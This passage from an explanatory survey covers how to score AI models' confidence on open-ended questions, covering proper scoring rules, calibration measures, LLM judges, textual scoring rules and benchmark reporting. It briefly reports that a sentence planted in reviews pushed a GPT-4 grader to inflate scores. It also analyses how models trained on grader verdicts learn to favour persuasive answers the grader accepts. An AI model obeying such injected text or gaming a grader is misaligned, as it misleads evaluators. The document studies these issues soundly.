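Ye and colleagues also retrained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method. To score its single answers on questions with several options, they divided the leftover probability equally among the other options. This can penalise a forecaster that considers some of those options likelier than others but can report only one answer. Suppose it gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. It reports the first with a confidence of 0.5, and the conversion gives each of the others about 0.167, which adds 0.032 to the expected penalty.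 The retrained model's penalty was 0.765, slightly worse than before training, although its accuracy had risen slightly. The conversion may account for some of the increase in penalty. Ye and colleagues say that the model also did worse because it searched for less evidence.

They also extended the earlier warning about dividing rewards by their standard deviation to questions with many outcomes. With large groups of sampled reports, the division pushes the model to report probabilities proportional to p(k)/σ(k), where p(k) is the honest probability of outcome k and σ(k) measures how much the rewards vary between reports when k occurs. If the honest probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the rewards vary half as much when the first outcome occurs as when any other does, training favours reporting about 0.57 for the first outcome. In an experiment with a logarithmic reward, the average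 quadratic penalty was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, while accuracy was about the same.

*WorldReasoner* (2026) also supplies options for some questions, but scores only the confidence in the option the agent selects. The penalty is the squared error of that confidence, with no reward for a correct answer, so it means little without the agent's accuracy, as the previous section showed. *WorldReasoner* gives no probability score for questions about quantities and dates.

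Supplying the options makes honest reporting easier to reward, but someone else has to think of the possibilities. AlphaBet's training does not cover free-form answers. Ye and colleagues say that extending it to them would require a way to score answers with the same meaning consistently without weakening the incentive to report accurate probabilities.

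## Evaluating probability reports on open-ended questions

A score for probability reports means little unless readers know which events it covers and who judged the answers. If a question asks for the date the First World War ended, a model that answers "1918" with 95 percent confidence looks well informed to a grader who accepts the year and badly overconfident to one who requires the full date. An evaluator has to settle these matters before the test begins.

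### A procedure

1. Fix the events. Decide whether the model will state its confidence in one answer, list several answers or give a whole distribution, and how to score refusals.
2. Fix what counts as the same answer. Write down how precise an answer must be and which paraphrases are equivalent.
3. Choose a strictly proper rule for those events. If the model picks its own answer, pay enough for correctness that it can't gain by answering badly.
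4. Check that honest reports have finite expected penalties. Confidence in a single answer always passes under the quadratic rule, but heavy-tailed forecasts of quantities may not.
5. Work out what a plausible dishonest report would lose, and check that the test has enough questions to detect it.
6. Publish all these choices with the score, together with the grader's error rates.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how to score refusals, because leaving them out favors models that refuse the hardest questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence. Open-ended questions have no such chance level, so the evaluator can instead treat a refusal as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, provided that the score also rewards correct answers.

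The definition of "the same answer" affects a model's estimated confidence as well as the grader's verdict. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) estimates confidence by drawing several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and counting how often each meaning appears. Suppose 12 of 20 samples say "November 1918" and 8 say "11 November 1918". The model's estimated confidence is 100 percent if they count as the same answer and 60 percent if they don't. If the grader groups answers differently from the way they were grouped to estimate confidence, the mismatch will look like miscalibration.

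Another version of the framework picks the answer from one set of samples and measures its frequency in a second set, which avoids a bias towards high confidence. If a model gives ten answers equal probability, the most frequent answer in ten samples usually appears two or three times, so using the same samples for both steps would suggest a confidence of 20 or 30 percent instead of 10.

To see how many questions a test needs, suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question but claims 80 percent. Its regret under the quadratic rule is 0.01 per question. On a single question, the difference between the penalties for the two reports has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the average difference reaches two standard errors only after about 340 questions. An exaggeration of 5 percentage points takes about 1,300 questions to detect, and one of 2 points takes 8,400.

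### Why calibration error is not enough

Many evaluators publish only a calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The table compares three models that are each right 20 percent of the time.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 on every question | 0 | 0.16 |
| Informative | 0.8 on a fifth of the questions, 0.05 on the rest | 0 | 0.07 |
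| Informative but inexact | 0.9 on the same fifth, 0.1 on the rest | 0.06 | 0.074 |

The inexact model has the worst calibration error, although it is far more useful than the constant model. Reporting 0.2 every time would reduce its calibration error to zero but more than double its Brier penalty.

On a finite test, calibration error can penalise an honest model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest model never states the same number twice, so each answer forms its own group, with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Its stated probability therefore differs from the group's accuracy by at least 1/3 on every question. If a model always says 0.5 instead, its calibration error shrinks towards zero as the test grows.

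Sorting similar confidences into bins reduces this problem but does not remove it. Replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, because overestimates in one bin can cancel underestimates in another. Hartline and colleagues prove that the other known calibration measures have the same defect.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that existing calibration measures were far from rewarding honesty when forecasters answer questions one after another. It proposed a measure under which honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) sets the stricter goal that honest forecasts should minimise the expected error however the outcomes depend on one another.

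For questions answered all at once, Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that meets the strict goal when outcomes are independent. It draws a random boundary between 0 and 1 and separates the reports below the boundary from those above it. In each part it adds up the differences between report and outcome, and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of questions, and averages over all boundaries. The expected result is a term that is zero for honest reports, plus

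Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)/T²,

where pₜ is the true probability for question t. No report can change this second term, so none can beat honesty.

The measure still barely rewards knowledge. If the evaluator draws the T questions at random, a short calculation shows that by always stating its average accuracy, a model loses only 1/T as much under this measure as under the Brier penalty. The Brier penalties of the constant and informative models in the table differ by 0.09. On a test of 2,500 questions, their scores on the new measure differ by 0.000036, which is less than the measure's chance variation. The measure is a good check on calibration, but evaluators should rank models by a proper score.

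### The scored event is the grader's verdict

A scoring rule sees only whether the grader accepted the answer. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of right answers and wrongly accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model is 90 percent sure that its answer is right, the probability of acceptance is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The report with the lowest expected penalty is 0.86, so a model trained on such verdicts learns to predict the grader's verdicts. Its lowest-penalty report always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. If the error rates are the same for every answer and the evaluator knows them, the evaluator can recover the model's belief by subtracting 0.05 from the report and dividing by 0.9.

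Grader errors do more damage when their rate depends on the answer. Suppose one answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, and another has only a 30 percent chance but is so persuasive that the grader accepts it 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. With the other error rates unchanged, the grader accepts the first answer with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.71. Even a reward that rules out deliberate errors favours the second answer, because such rewards lead a model to choose whatever the grader is most likely to accept.

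Mistakes in the answer key have the same effects. An evaluator can measure both kinds of error by asking experts to re-mark a random sample of answers. If the sample has 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the evaluator can estimate an error rate near 5 percent to within about 3 percentage points.

### Judges that state their own uncertainty

A judge could give the probability that an answer is right instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built such a judge from a language model with about 27 billion parameters. Given a mathematics problem and a response, but not the reference answer, it outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. They asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

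They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using the judge's probability as the reward. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training on the answer key instead raised it to 76.9 percent, and training on random rewards raised it to 72.8 percent. On the answers the model wrote during training, the judge had a calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier penalty of 0.077. When the same underlying model judged through its ordinary next-token probabilities, the calibration error was 0.141 and the Brier penalty was 0.106.

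The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 percent were. If its probabilities had been turned into yes-or-no verdicts, the judge would have accepted 65 percent of right answers and 9 to 10 percent of wrong ones. If those rates applied to every answer, a model that was 90 percent sure of being right should report about 0.59.

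The model was not trained to state its confidence, but we can work out what it would learn if it were. If the penalty is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the judge's probability, the best report is the judge's average probability, given everything the model knows. That matches the true chance of being right only if the judge is calibrated on every type of question the model can recognise. A model that can recognise these hard problems would learn to report an average confidence of about 0.28 on them.

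Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled hard answers. In their test on programming problems, this reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The training results come from one small model, with one run per reward, and cover only mathematics, so they do not show how the method would work on essays or medical advice.

### Scoring free text through fixed questions

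A long answer makes many claims and may not state any probabilities. In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) score such texts by reducing each one to reports on a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. They tested the method on students' reviews of one another's homework, treating the instructor's reviews as the truth.

A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment into points, such as "the base case is correct". It then records which points each instructor review supports, and the frequency of each point serves as its prior probability. Finally, it reads the student's review and records whether the student agrees or disagrees with each point, treating silence as a report of the prior.

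The table gives the rewards for a point with a prior probability of 0.2, under the rule they mainly used.

| Student's review | Instructor agrees with the point | Instructor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |

Students who know the instructor's view do best by stating it. Those who know nothing expect 0.5 whatever they write, so the rule is proper but gives them no reason to admit ignorance instead of guessing. (The formula in *ElicitationGPT* swaps the 0 and the 0.375, which would make disagreeing better than silence for such a student.)

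Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is optimal if the language model reads every text perfectly and each student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a student who is 70 percent sure. A second theorem allows any reading errors, but covers only students who have not looked at the homework. The language model turns whatever they write, including any tricks, into some fixed report, and under a proper rule no fixed report has a higher expected score than the prior.

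In three courses with between 12 and 24 student reviewers each, their most consistent version had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 with students' overall grades, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructor's own scores for the reviews. Scores requested directly from GPT-4 matched the instructor's scores better in two of the courses, but were easy to manipulate. Adding a sentence to the reviews that told the model to score slightly higher raised scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned about such tricks.

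A proper rule may still reward the wrong things, such as comments on typing errors. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the rewards for each point to match the instructor's scores as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper. On 22 assignments, the fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.717 with the instructor's, compared with 0.294 for the unfitted rule. The fitted rewards apply only to one assignment's list of points, so a new assignment needs new instructor scores.

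Lu and colleagues replace the perfect reader with one that misreads a student's view of any point less than half the time, and state that the method is then proper. This condition is enough for the rule in the table, but not for every proper rule that their fitting could select. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared error, the prior is again 0.2, and a student knows that the instructor disagrees with the point. If the reader reverses a stated disagreement 40 percent of the time but always recognises silence, reporting the disagreement scores 0.6 on average and saying nothing scores 0.96. Honest reporting scores higher than silence only if the reader reverses fewer than 4 percent of such statements.

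### Metrics that compare a text with a reference

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring a text against a reference text, using seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They measured how well the scores agreed with human ratings, whether scores fell when they removed information from a text, and whether scores rose when they rephrased or padded it.

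Language models acting as judges agreed most closely with human ratings but were easy to fool. Depending on the model, manipulation significantly raised their scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The best new metric splits the reference into separate statements and uses a language model to check whether the text supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated reference, so that generic remarks gain nothing. No manipulation significantly raised its scores, and it missed the loss of information in only 3 of 37 tests. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the judges.

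The theory behind the metric uses mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. Rewriting a text without access to the reference cannot increase its mutual information with the reference. Xu and colleagues prove that if the metric estimates mutual information to within ε on average, for the original texts and under every manipulation, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. They acknowledge that this accuracy is a strong assumption, since a language model may evaluate unusual texts poorly. Their tests used a fixed set of manipulations, and training a model against the metric might produce others. The metric rewards informative text and doesn't use reported probabilities, so it can't replace a proper score for stated confidence.

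### What benchmarks report in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test that has open-ended questions and records models' confidence in their answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About three quarters of its 2,500 questions are not multiple choice. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks models by accuracy and lists a calibration error for most of them, but no proper score. The page identifies o3-mini as the language model that grades the answers but doesn't give the grader's error rate.

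The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap. Apart from small effects of grouping, its square is the part of the Brier penalty that comes from miscalibration. In November 2026, the models in second and third place had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 percent. The third-place model's Brier penalty was therefore at least about 0.26. Stating 46 percent confidence on every question would have lowered it to 0.25. The leading model had an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39 percent, and the published figures aren't enough to determine whether its confidence was more useful than a constant. Scale Labs could find out by calculating the Brier penalty from the confidences and verdicts it already collects.

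Other evaluators penalise wrong answers without asking for a probability. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions, because scoring only correct answers encourages models to guess. Its main index rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones equally, with no penalty for refusing. This is the choice between answering and abstaining described earlier, with a threshold of 50 percent, so a model that is 51 percent sure gets the same score for the same answer as one that is 99 percent sure. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the company's broader Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5 percent.

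Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents, measures calibration separately from discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which tasks it will solve. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Forecasting tests such as FutureSim also publish a quadratic score for the whole list of answers, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.
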